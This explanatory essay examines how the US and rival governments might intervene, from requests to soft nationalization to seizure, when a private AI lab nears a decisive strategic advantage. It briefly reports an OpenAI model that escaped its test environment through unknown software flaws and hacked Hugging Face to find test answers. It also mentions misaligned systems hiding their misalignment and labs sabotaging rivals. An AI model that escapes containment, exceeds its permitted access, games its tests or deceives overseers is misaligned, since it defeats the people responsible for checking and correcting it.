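# Government intervention when a private AI company nears decisive strategic advantage

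## Decisive strategic advantage, private labs and the ways a state can step in

Private companies known as frontier labs build the world's most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. AI research is intellectual work, so a company with AGI could use it to design better AI, which could then design still better AI. Many researchers expect this loop to end in superintelligence, AI far more able than the best human experts in every field that matters. Some plans for surviving this transition rely on the leading company to reach powerful AI first and use the months before anyone else catches up to make the world safe from what follows. Such plans work only if governments allow them or fail to prevent them.

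### What the advantage would be

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to dominate the world completely, if it chose to. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since the holder may have to be safe from every present and future attack. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and block rival projects by sabotage, persuasion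 or force. The note acknowledges that this is speculative.

Nearly every aspect of a decisive strategic advantage is easier to picture for a state than for a company. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of KatjaGrace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States may have held such an advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had just survived losing most of its industry to the German invasion. KatjaGrace replied that even if the country could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard. A frontier lab is in the same position as that small group.

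One estimate from the session was that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano remarked that even then it would have only a modest share of world output (10,000 times $1 billion is $10 trillion). Frontier labs now spend far more than $1 billion a year, so they would need a smaller multiple. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce everyone if it can defeat the militaries that matter. Christiano did see one way for a small firm to leap ahead. If AI research abruptly became the most valuable resource, a firm with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Without such a jump, he thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to take everyone else's.

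A company has no army and no territory. It runs its models on chips that other firms make, in data centres that need a great deal of electricity and that some government's police can enter. How much this matters depends on the route to superintelligence. Forethought observes that the leading project extends its lead more the further it can progress without outside suppliers. A company that could reach superintelligence with better software, on chips it already had, would be much less exposed than one that needed new factories first.

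An AI company could shift some of its exposure to seizure from one government to others, but not eliminate it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggested that an AGI company spread its data centres over several countries. This would make seizure harder for the host government, which governs the country where the company and its main staff and computers are. The same paper also lists seizing the data centres as a last resort among the powers of the other countries.

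### Private exit

A private exit is a plan in which a company that remains under its own control uses its lead to end the period in which AI could cause a global catastrophe. The safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a detailed playbook for this, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), about an imaginary responsible developer named Magma. Magma builds as fast as it can until AI speeds up its software research about threefold, then aims for one of several end points. It might hand research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy and capable as its own staff, or join other developers in a pause of more than about four months. If it can do neither, it slows down alone and lets others overtake it. This hardly counts as an exit, because whoever takes the lead could still cause a catastrophe.

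The obvious way for a company to use a lead is to stop advancing capabilities and move its researchers and computers to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. How much this achieves depends on the length of the lead. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put it at two to nine months for a leading company acting alone, and one to three years if the US government secures the time. Clymer points out that AI assistants might let a company do more with a short lead, since eight months of work at ten times the normal pace would equal more than six years at the normal pace.

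Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is much less hopeful. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he called three months nowhere near enough and thought that even a year would probably fall short. A core reason is that a misaligned system clever enough to understand its situation could hide its misalignment until doing so was no longer useful. This also counts against the tenfold figure, which is only illustrative, because the assistants doing those six years of work are the same systems whose honesty is in doubt.

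Outsiders would also find safety work the hardest part of the plan to see. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, a practice called internal deployment. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automated AI development could speed up progress so much that governments fail to recognize new threats. The company's staff will still know, however, and investors will ask why so many of its computers no longer serve paying customers.

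Every other part of a private exit requires the company to win other people's cooperation or defeat them. The company can give its safety methods to competitors, who then have to test and adopt them. It can build defences against dangerous systems that others develop later, but these protect nobody until software firms, hospitals and armies install them. Magma might prepare for this by winning military contracts and selling advisory software to members of government. The company can also try to persuade its competitors to stop, but it will probably have to reveal a good deal about what it has built to be believed. If persuasion fails, it can try to stop them by sabotage or force. This would require something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and the company would be committing crimes at home and perhaps starting a war abroad.

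Even preparing for a private exit involves the state. A leading company has to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. According to *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, security experts say that protection against the most capable states requires close work with government agencies, which have years of experience breaking into companies, and that this work cannot wait until the last minute. A company that seriously prepared for a private exit would therefore have officials reviewing its defences well before its lead was large enough to use.

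### The range of interventions

A host government can intervene in many ways short of taking over the company. The table lists options from mild to severe.

| Intervention | What the host government does | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Officials ask for a delay, a briefing or access to a model | Everything; it can refuse |
| Contract terms | The government attaches conditions to what it buys | Everything, if it can afford to lose the sale |
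| Mandatory testing | The law obliges the company to let examiners test a model before release | What it builds, and what it does with a model that passes |
| Release restriction | An order forbids the sale of a model, or access for some users, such as foreigners | The model, and its use inside the company |
| Security supervision | Officials vet staff, set security rules and work on site | The direction of research, with officials watching |
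| Equity stake | The state buys or demands shares | Daily management; the rest depends on the votes that come with the shares |
| Seizure | The state takes ownership or direct command, which is nationalization | Very little, beyond what its staff know and may decline to share |

The order is rough, since a small shareholding without votes would trouble most companies less than officials working in their laboratories. For a private exit, the important dividing line is just below release restriction. A company could fully comply with a ban on release and still keep its lead by using the model internally to build the next one. To affect that internal use, a government has to intervene inside the company or cut off its chips and power.

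Officials can also combine the measures in the middle rows until they control the key decisions without owning any of the company. This is soft nationalization, and American defence contractors already work under something like it. The US government typically owns no stake in firms such as Lockheed Martin, as Bostrom notes, but it is their main customer, gives their staff security clearances and places its own employees in their plants. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president make them put national defence orders first. The government could also use its powers to extend a company's lead, through subsidies or rules that hold back competitors.

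Rival states have fewer and harsher options. They can spy on the company and steal its weights, which ends the lead without force. They can pressure its host country by threatening war or, in an example from Forethought, by withholding essential chipmaking components until they get access to the weights. They can also escalate to sabotage, most likely by cyberattack, or to open attack on the data centres.

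These options depend on how strong the company's security is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a threat of sabotage can work only if security is strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to monitor the company and interfere. A company that protected its weights very well might therefore leave rival states with only the more violent options.

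### Three questions that people run together

Writers on the subject often fail to separate whether a state would want to act, whether it could, and whether it would act in time. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes an example from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom expected that once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be close, intelligence agencies would probably start to watch the relevant projects. Any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". That the state could do this, and do it promptly, does not follow from the agencies' interest. Carrigan found the passage politically naive, above all for assuming that technology firms had no close ties to the national security establishment already. But such ties mainly affect what officials would want. They might lead officials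 to move sooner against a company they know well, or to leave a friendly one alone.

Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government-led project to end up ruling the world, because the company's government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can step in once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful. The government's advantage in force is hard to dispute, although soldiers who can easily seize a data centre cannot make its researchers do good work. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the company's growing power will become clear while the government can still step in.

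Whether a government can intervene in time depends on how quickly it can notice a development, decide what to do and carry it out, compared with the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that any arrangement relying entirely on ordinary regulation would fail to keep pace with a fast takeoff. Barnett and Scher apply the same test to rivals, who must remain able to detect and sabotage the other side's progress faster than it can reach a decisive advantage.

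An intervention needs a yes to all three questions, so the probabilities multiply:

P(state acts in time) = P(wants to) × P(can, if it wants to) × P(in time, if it wants to and can)

Someone who is 80% sure of each factor should be only about 51% sure of the result. But more than one state might intervene. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's host and one rival each had a 51% chance of acting, and that the two chances were independent. The company would then have only about a 24% chance of avoiding intervention by both. In reality the chances are linked, because a secret leap would surprise every state at once, and this makes the company more likely to avoid both.

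### Four views of what would happen

Some people expect the host government to take over the company because they think no state would leave a decisive economic and military advantage in private hands. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would bring such an advantage.

Others expect the government to take control without taking ownership. Officials would use contracts, orders, security rules and licences to make the decisions they care about, while the company would keep its shareholders and keep paying its staff.

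Another view is that a company could stay in charge to the end. Governments are slow to notice new developments and even slower to legislate, so the company might be out of their reach by the time officials understood what it had.

Some writers expect the first move to come from rival states, which have the most to fear from the company and the least influence over it. The best-known version of this view is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

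What happens could combine these. Governments might also agree with one another to halt the most dangerous development altogether, which Barnett and Scher would prefer.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

The question has become practical. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the coding tasks they can finish alone, and by July 2026 the best models had become too capable for its benchmark. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that month that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In *AI 2040*, the new scenario from his group, the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not acted. The interview also covered an OpenAI model that used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test.

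The US government intervened in the leading AI companies during 2026, and some of the people who build AI systems wanted it to do more. Nolan (2026) reported in late July, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they had asked the government to help them build a plan for slowing AI down.

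## The view that the state would take the project over

The best-known forecast of a government takeover is Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, and asked readers to imagine Uber improvising the atomic bomb. He wrote that he would normally oppose heavy government involvement in technology, and that he changed his mind about AI only after joining a lab. But his main claim is a prediction that the government will step in regardless of what he or anyone else prefers, and regardless of which party holds the White House.

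### How officials would come to act

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to respond to advanced AI much as it responded to covid in the spring of 2020. In late February, when covid was already spreading, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He concludes that the government responds late and clumsily to a threat that grows exponentially, but with extraordinary force once the threat is close.

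Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same course. In his forecast, by about 2025 or 2026 AI earns large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office work. Scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that superintelligence is near, much as physicists came to agree that an atomic bomb was possible before the wartime Manhattan Project built one. Meanwhile, a model does something frightening, such as helping novices make a bioweapon or hacking critical systems by itself. Officials may also discover that Chinese spies have been inside the leading labs, and he thinks this is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger for a state takeover.

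He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, the government project to be under way by 2028 at the latest, and superintelligence to follow by 2030. As of late 2026, the latest date he gave for the government project is about two years away.

Covid was in some respects easier for governments to respond to. Full hospitals made the pandemic impossible to ignore, and officials knew which buildings to close. A lab's internal deployment of AI is far easier to miss, and officials have never run a frontier lab. Aschenbrenner leaves open whether the government will understand what is happening a couple of years ahead or only in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when AI systems are already rapidly building better ones. In the second case he expects chaos, because foreign spies will already have stolen the secrets and the model weights.

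### Why a company could not keep it

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly enough to require a government project. Like the experts Clymer cites, he thinks a company could not keep out Chinese intelligence without the state's help. He has in mind extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure government rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical defence of the data centres. A company that accepted all of this could hide or withhold very little from the state.

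He also expects officials to refuse to leave such a powerful weapon under a chief executive's command. By then AI systems would be doing most of the employees' work, so an executive might be able to stage a coup without their cooperation. Governments at least have courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. He says the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them, apparently referring to the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023.

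On safety, he foresees a year in which the situation changes every week. A lab might want to delay its next training run by three months because its alignment tests look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports suggest China has stolen the lab's weights and is racing ahead. Competing companies would have commercial reasons to continue, and he shares Bostrom's doubt that ordinary regulation could keep up. He is not confident that a government project would handle this competently either, but he prefers it to leaving the decision with startups.

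These are arguments that the country needs a government project. Aschenbrenner's prediction that it will get one also assumes that officials will agree with him once they regard superintelligence as a matter of national security. That is plausible for security and command, since officials would be protecting their own power. It is much less plausible for safety, because an official who fears losing to China may want the three-month delay even less than the company does.

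### What the takeover would look like

The project Aschenbrenner describes would probably leave the companies with their owners. He thinks literal nationalization is possible, but expects something smoother, like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would more or less "voluntarily" merge, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the large cloud computing firms. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

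He concedes in a footnote that this would involve private companies more than is usual for a weapon of mass destruction. American companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess an assembled one.

On paper this is close to soft nationalization, except for the merger. Under ordinary contracts and security rules, a leading company could stay ahead of its competitors and decide what to do with its lead, but in a merged project under one chain of command, it would have no lead of its own and could not attempt a private exit. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes another way to centralize development, without buying anyone out. The government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model.

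### Support in Washington

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the same comparison. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Despite the program's name, it would give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding, as The Decoder reported in *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. A company with such a contract would be richer and might well extend its lead. The recommendation is good evidence that some people in Washington see AGI as a strategic prize, but it does little to show that they would take it away from the companies.

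In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of the largest models to join a Department of Energy testing programme and give the department their code and weights on request. Those that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Planning for nationalization is far from carrying it out, but officials who already had a plan and a copy of the weights could act much faster.

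The fullest study of how a national project might work is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from Gladstone AI, a company that investigates the national security risks of AI. It draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. Harris and Harris concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They added that China freely spies on American companies while US agencies do not, so the Chinese government may at times know more than the US government about OpenAI's most advanced work.

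Harris and Harris fear that China will notice when an American lab gets close to superintelligence. Chinese agents would then copy what they need, quietly sabotage the lab's further work, and hand the technology to Chinese companies to finish. If this is right, a company planning a private exit is relying on a lead that could vanish just as it becomes valuable. But the claim that every lab is compromised rests largely on unnamed insiders. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite, such as a former Google engineer who stole trade secrets and a hacking group that targeted OpenAI employees, show that China is trying hard and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has compromised every lab.

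Harris and Harris left open whether the government should nationalize the labs, hire them or merely offer them incentives. But a researcher at one lab took Jeremie Harris aside during a tour and asked him to recommend nationalization.

Their findings also raise a problem for Aschenbrenner's timetable. They expect the government to recognize the need for a project abruptly, but a secure project needs a new data centre, designed for security from the start, and many components that currently come from China. Moving those supply chains would take years. The government could therefore seize a lab within days and still wait years for the security that was supposed to justify the seizure. That delay might not save a private exit, since the seizure itself would end it.

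What might wake the government up? The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, names four possible triggers:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning;
- a major training run or jump in capability that officials learn about too late or cannot evaluate;
- military dependence on frontier models;
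- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

A company attempting a private exit would almost certainly produce the first of these, and would also risk the second if it tried to hide what it had. The same article judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalization, but that it remained an option in a crisis.

### Calls for public ownership in 2026

Public ownership of AI companies became a mainstream proposal in the summer of 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to security. On 5 June President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. He spoke of making the public a partner in the AI revolution. A few days later he said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public".

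OpenAI responded with an offer. In early July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was floating a plan for every leading AI company to give 5% of its equity to a US sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), described the scheme as Trump demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. If he was right, OpenAI was offering the shares partly to avoid something worse. A 5% holder could not outvote the other shareholders, so the plan could have left Altman with more freedom than a hostile White House would.

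Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50% on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. His office estimated that the fund could begin by paying every American more than $1,000 a year. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an op-ed he wrote before introducing the bill, Sanders argued that the companies had built their models from everyone's books, code and conversations, without permission or payment, and owed everyone a share of the proceeds.

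His plan would also give the public some control. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use its voting shares to block harmful decisions. Sanders said that the American people must be able to slow AI down. His op-ed also proposed equal government representation on each company's board. Board seats would matter more than the votes, because companies seldom ask shareholders how to use a model internally, while directors can at least demand to know how it is used.

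The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders agreed with the senator's goals but not his method. They preferred a public option, in which public institutions would build and run their own models, as Harvard's Berkman Klein Center summarized in *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026). By August they had also proposed, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), that the government take over the two companies if investors abandoned them, and run their research as national laboratories and their data centres as public utilities. In this plan the state steps in because a company has failed, whereas a company near a decisive strategic advantage would have investors competing to fund it.

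Others on the left wanted full nationalization at once. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) based its case on livelihoods, arguing that executives who predict that their products will devastate employment have little reason to object if the public takes part of their companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman came closer to the security argument in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. But he also suspected that some of the companies' apocalyptic predictions were meant to inflate their share prices.

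Most of these proposals offer little evidence about whether officials would seize a company to stop it from using its power. A government that owns AI shares to pay its citizens a dividend has a reason to keep the company profitable, which might make the government slower to halt dangerous work. But shares can also give a government control over a company. The Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The proposals also show that a president, a socialist senator and the head of OpenAI could all openly discuss partial public ownership, which would make it easier for a later government to justify taking control for security reasons.

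### Would officials hold back?

Aschenbrenner predicts that the state would take the project over, so an objection weakens his case only if it gives a reason to expect that officials wouldn't try or would fail. Much of the criticism concerns whether a takeover would be wise, but governments sometimes act unwisely.

Cost might stop governments from taking over the project. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, points out that electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet all matter enormously to armies, yet governments mostly buy them as customers, and often aren't the largest customers. Large-scale nationalization is expensive, and the reply argues that a state does not need it to protect secrets or stay ahead. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, more than four times the $200 billion federal research and development portfolio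 that Schneier and Sanders cite.

Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence will resemble nuclear weapons more than the internet, because a lead of a few months could decide a war. He also expects the cost of computing clusters to leave only two or three leading developers, so the government would have few companies to absorb, and contracts would let it do so without buying them. The two sides disagree about whether AI's power will spread through the whole economy, as electricity's did, or accumulate in one place. The electricity comparison may well be the better one for AI in general, but it fails for a company near a decisive strategic advantage, because no electricity company was ever able to defeat the government.

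A takeover could also damage the lab the state was trying to acquire. The Cairo Review says a nationalized lab in China might lose its best researchers, slow down and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computers. The same could happen in America. Schneier and Sanders would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave. Aschenbrenner would keep the staff under surveillance in a secure facility. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, many of whom might fail a strict security check.

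Defence contracting would make it easier to keep staff, since the companies could go on paying private salaries. Losing staff may also matter less if AI systems are doing most of the research by the time the government takes over, because it would then need the computers and the model weights more than the people. In that case, a late takeover would be easier for the state than an early one, provided that enough staff stayed to explain how the systems work.

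Automation also weakens Aschenbrenner's case for trusting the government. He trusts it partly because generals can refuse illegal orders, and distrusts chief executives because AI would let them do without their employees. But a president in command of the same systems would need fewer generals. Merging the labs would also remove competitors that might have exposed or resisted an abuse. This fits Forethought's judgement that a government-led project is likelier than a company to end up ruling the world. Aschenbrenner and Gladstone both see this danger and propose safeguards. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders. Gladstone's Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person could use the technology unchecked. These safeguards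 would take time to design, which a government acting in a panic would not have. The danger is also unlikely to deter the officials who would gain the power.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all public ownership of AI companies, from a full takeover to a minority stake. He argues that officials would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support, and that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to reform the board, but Kahn found it so protective of existing airlines that he helped to abolish it. Thierer also fears that officials with influence over AI companies could threaten free speech by pressing them to change their models' output. He thinks the United States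 would lose to China by copying its methods. He would deal with the risks of AI through general taxes and regulations.

Thierer's history is persuasive about ordinary industries, and his warning about speech applies especially to a single national model. But he is defending a market in which many companies compete and newcomers can overtake the leaders. That market would be gone by the time one company was near a decisive strategic advantage, and officials would be choosing between a private monopoly and a public one.

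A national project would also alarm other countries. The Cairo Review says the greatest danger is that Washington and Beijing will each read the other's steps towards state control as preparation for war. It reports that Chinese analysts already see American labs as part of the national security system, and that evidence of a dangerous American breakthrough might push Beijing to tighten control over its own labs. Harris and Harris want the American project to disrupt similar projects abroad from the start, which would give Beijing further cause for alarm.

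Their defence is that the race has already begun. They cite a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan (about $137 billion at market exchange rates) in AI infrastructure, though they say only that it could be seen as a first step towards a coordinated national strategy. Aschenbrenner hopes to calm other countries by sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promising not to use it against them if they give up their own projects. China would have to trust that promise while the United States was building the means to break it. If China did not trust it, sabotage might look safer than waiting, and the government would face the same hostility the company had faced before the takeover.

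## The view that the state would take control without taking ownership

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis that responds to Aschenbrenner, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argue that the US government might be able to control the leading AI companies without buying or merging them. They expect officials to gain control one measure at a time as national security concerns grow, and to nationalize a lab outright only as a last resort. This is a forecast, and they say they do not advocate any of the measures they describe.

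### Why a full takeover looked unlikely to them

Some of the reasons given for this view are political. American policymakers have generally preferred markets to direct state management since the 1980s, and many credit competition between private labs for the country's lead over China. A takeover would remove that competition, along with the variety of technical approaches it produces.

Other reasons for this view are practical. By 2024 the industry had attracted more than $1 trillion of private funding and employed tens of thousands of people. Some frontier labs belong to companies such as Google, which plan their other products around the labs' models, so the government could not easily take over a lab without the rest of the company. It might also want to take over Nvidia, which in 2024 had about 80% of the AI chip market and was worth $3 trillion. The Cairo Review adds that a direct takeover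 would raise questions about compensation, liability, antitrust and the Constitution that nobody could settle quickly.

One reader objected that these arguments treat AI as a normal technology, and that a government worried enough about superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. Some of the precedents Cheng and Katzke cite support this objection. During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and then of General Motors.

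Cheng and Katzke replied that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that officials mostly want control over particular things, such as cyberattacks, weapons and what reaches China. They argued that ownership would add little and would cause legal and political trouble. They also thought policymakers might need three to five years to become as concerned as AI researchers, and would try milder measures in the meantime.

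This reply is stronger when the government wants to use AI than when it fears AI. In the most extreme of the paper's three scenarios, set in 2035, a biotech startup discovers a technique that makes it easy to design viruses targeting particular ethnic groups. The government buys the company and bans similar research elsewhere. A frontier lab near a decisive strategic advantage would be at least as dangerous as that startup, and the main difference is that the lab would cost more to buy.

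### The thirteen sets of measures

Cheng and Katzke sort the government's options into thirteen sets, each running from mild to severe.

| What the measures cover | A mild version | A severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Officials receive live data on the lab's operations | Officials work permanently inside the lab |
| Management | Officials advise the company's leaders | The government appoints key executives |
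| Joint projects | The government buys particular AI systems | Key teams move into a federal agency |
| Development | The lab reports its largest training runs | The government bans training above a set size |
| Customers | The lab names its major customers | A government agency becomes the only distributor |
| Uses | The lab reports how people use and misuse its models | An agency decides every permitted use |
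| Computing power | Labs and chipmakers report what they have | The government owns the main computing clusters |
| Staff | Key researchers need security clearances | The government employs and assigns them |
| Research | The government classifies some findings | The government owns the intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | The lab reports break-ins | Government hackers test the lab's defences |
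| Containment | The lab isolates its models during tests | A federal agency holds an off switch |
| Shares | The government buys 10–25% of the company | The government buys all of it |
| Profits | The law stops the lab from shifting profits abroad | The government caps investors' returns |

Most of these have American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps resident inspectors at power plants. But Cheng and Katzke acknowledge that assigning researchers to jobs by government order would amount to conscription and be unprecedented.

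Another reader pointed out that many industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling them nationalized. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term did not fit many of the individual measures, especially monitoring, which leaves a lab in control of the training runs it reports.

### How the measures accumulate

Cheng and Katzke expected government involvement to grow over two to five years. Whether it reached full nationalization would probably depend on how well the earlier measures worked.

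The Cairo Review describes a similar escalation. Officials first seek visibility through reports, tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. They then require permission for some activities, such as releasing a model or giving certain customers access. Next, they involve the lab in state work through classified projects, secure sites and priority access to chips and power. A takeover becomes a serious option only if all this fails or there is a crisis. Each dispute gives agencies a reason to seek more power over the next release, so control may grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation.

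Events in 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release and explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, noted that the order still created a government benchmark for recognizing when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. According to Lawfare, people had already worried that voluntary review would become licensing in practice. By the autumn, the Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this had happened.

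### A scenario, step by step

The middle one of Cheng and Katzke's three scenarios begins in late 2029. American intelligence agencies learn that China is developing swarms of autonomous, AI-controlled drones that could break through Taiwan's defences. The news leaks, the public is alarmed, and the US government concludes that it has left AI companies alone for too long. It responds with five measures.

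The government first expands its partnerships with private labs and requires them to devote substantial resources to military AI. A company that had planned to use its lead to work on alignment can no longer move all its researchers and computers to that work.

The government then requires security clearances for key researchers on frontier models and defence projects. The company still chooses whom to hire, but officials can keep anyone off the work by refusing a clearance.

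The next measure is strict controls on sharing important research with people in countries that are not American allies. A company following Clymer's playbook might want to give its safety methods to a Chinese competitor, but under these controls it would need the government's permission.

The government also places representatives on the companies' boards to make sure the labs' work serves American defence. These directors would learn of any plan for a private exit that came before the board. They might also be able to vote it down, since board representation in Cheng and Katzke's list ranges from a single seat to full control.

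Anyone who wants to own or use the most advanced chips needs a permit. The permits are mainly meant to stop smuggling to China, but they would also let officials decide how fast an American lab could grow.

Under the five measures, the shareholders would still own the company, and it could keep its chief executive and sell its products. None of the measures forbids a private exit, but officials would have to agree to almost every part of one, including any long pause for safety. Cheng and Katzke predicted that the US government would not choose to slow frontier AI without an international agreement that included China. A company under soft nationalization might therefore lose its freedom to slow down before it lost anything else.

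### Whose refusal is final?

A government would not need to own a private company to stop it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because that outcome depends on a few decisions: who may use the company's best model, who may work on it, and when to release it or share what the company has learned. A government that makes these decisions does not need the company's profits or control of its everyday business. The Cairo Review similarly says that the real issue behind nationalization is who has custody of a model, who can release it or gain access to it, and who has the final say.

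Government control over who uses a company's technology could also stop part of the company's research. An export-control directive forbids a company to give foreign persons access to a technology, and this includes its own foreign employees. Khawam and Schnabel warned in Just Security in July 2026 that this legal risk is greatest for foreign staff who work with unreleased models, weights and source code. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the directive that the US government issued in June as a direct expression of the control it can exert over any AI lab.

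A company stops being private in the sense that matters here if the state has enough control over it. A useful test is whose refusal is final when the company and the government disagree about a decision on which a private exit depends. This depends on whether the company can go ahead if officials say no, and whether officials can make it comply if it refuses.

A company can still count as private if the state can veto its sales, as drug companies do even though they need approval before selling a medicine. The decisions that matter most for an exit are internal: what the strongest model works on, which people and computers the company assigns to it, and who receives a copy of the weights. Once officials can overrule the company on any of these decisions that is essential to its plan, the company is no longer private in the relevant sense, whoever owns the shares.

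A court ruling also has to come in time. A company might challenge an order and win six months later, but if its lead was only three months, the order was final in practice. An order is also final in practice if the company could lawfully ignore it but is afraid to, because the government is its largest customer or can delay its chip supply.

Proposals that otherwise look alike can differ in whether the government could block a deployment. OpenAI wrote in its blueprint for federal regulation that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the government evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. The company would therefore make the final decision on release. The paper contrasts OpenAI's plan with a rival framework that includes a power to block or reverse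 deployments that fail.

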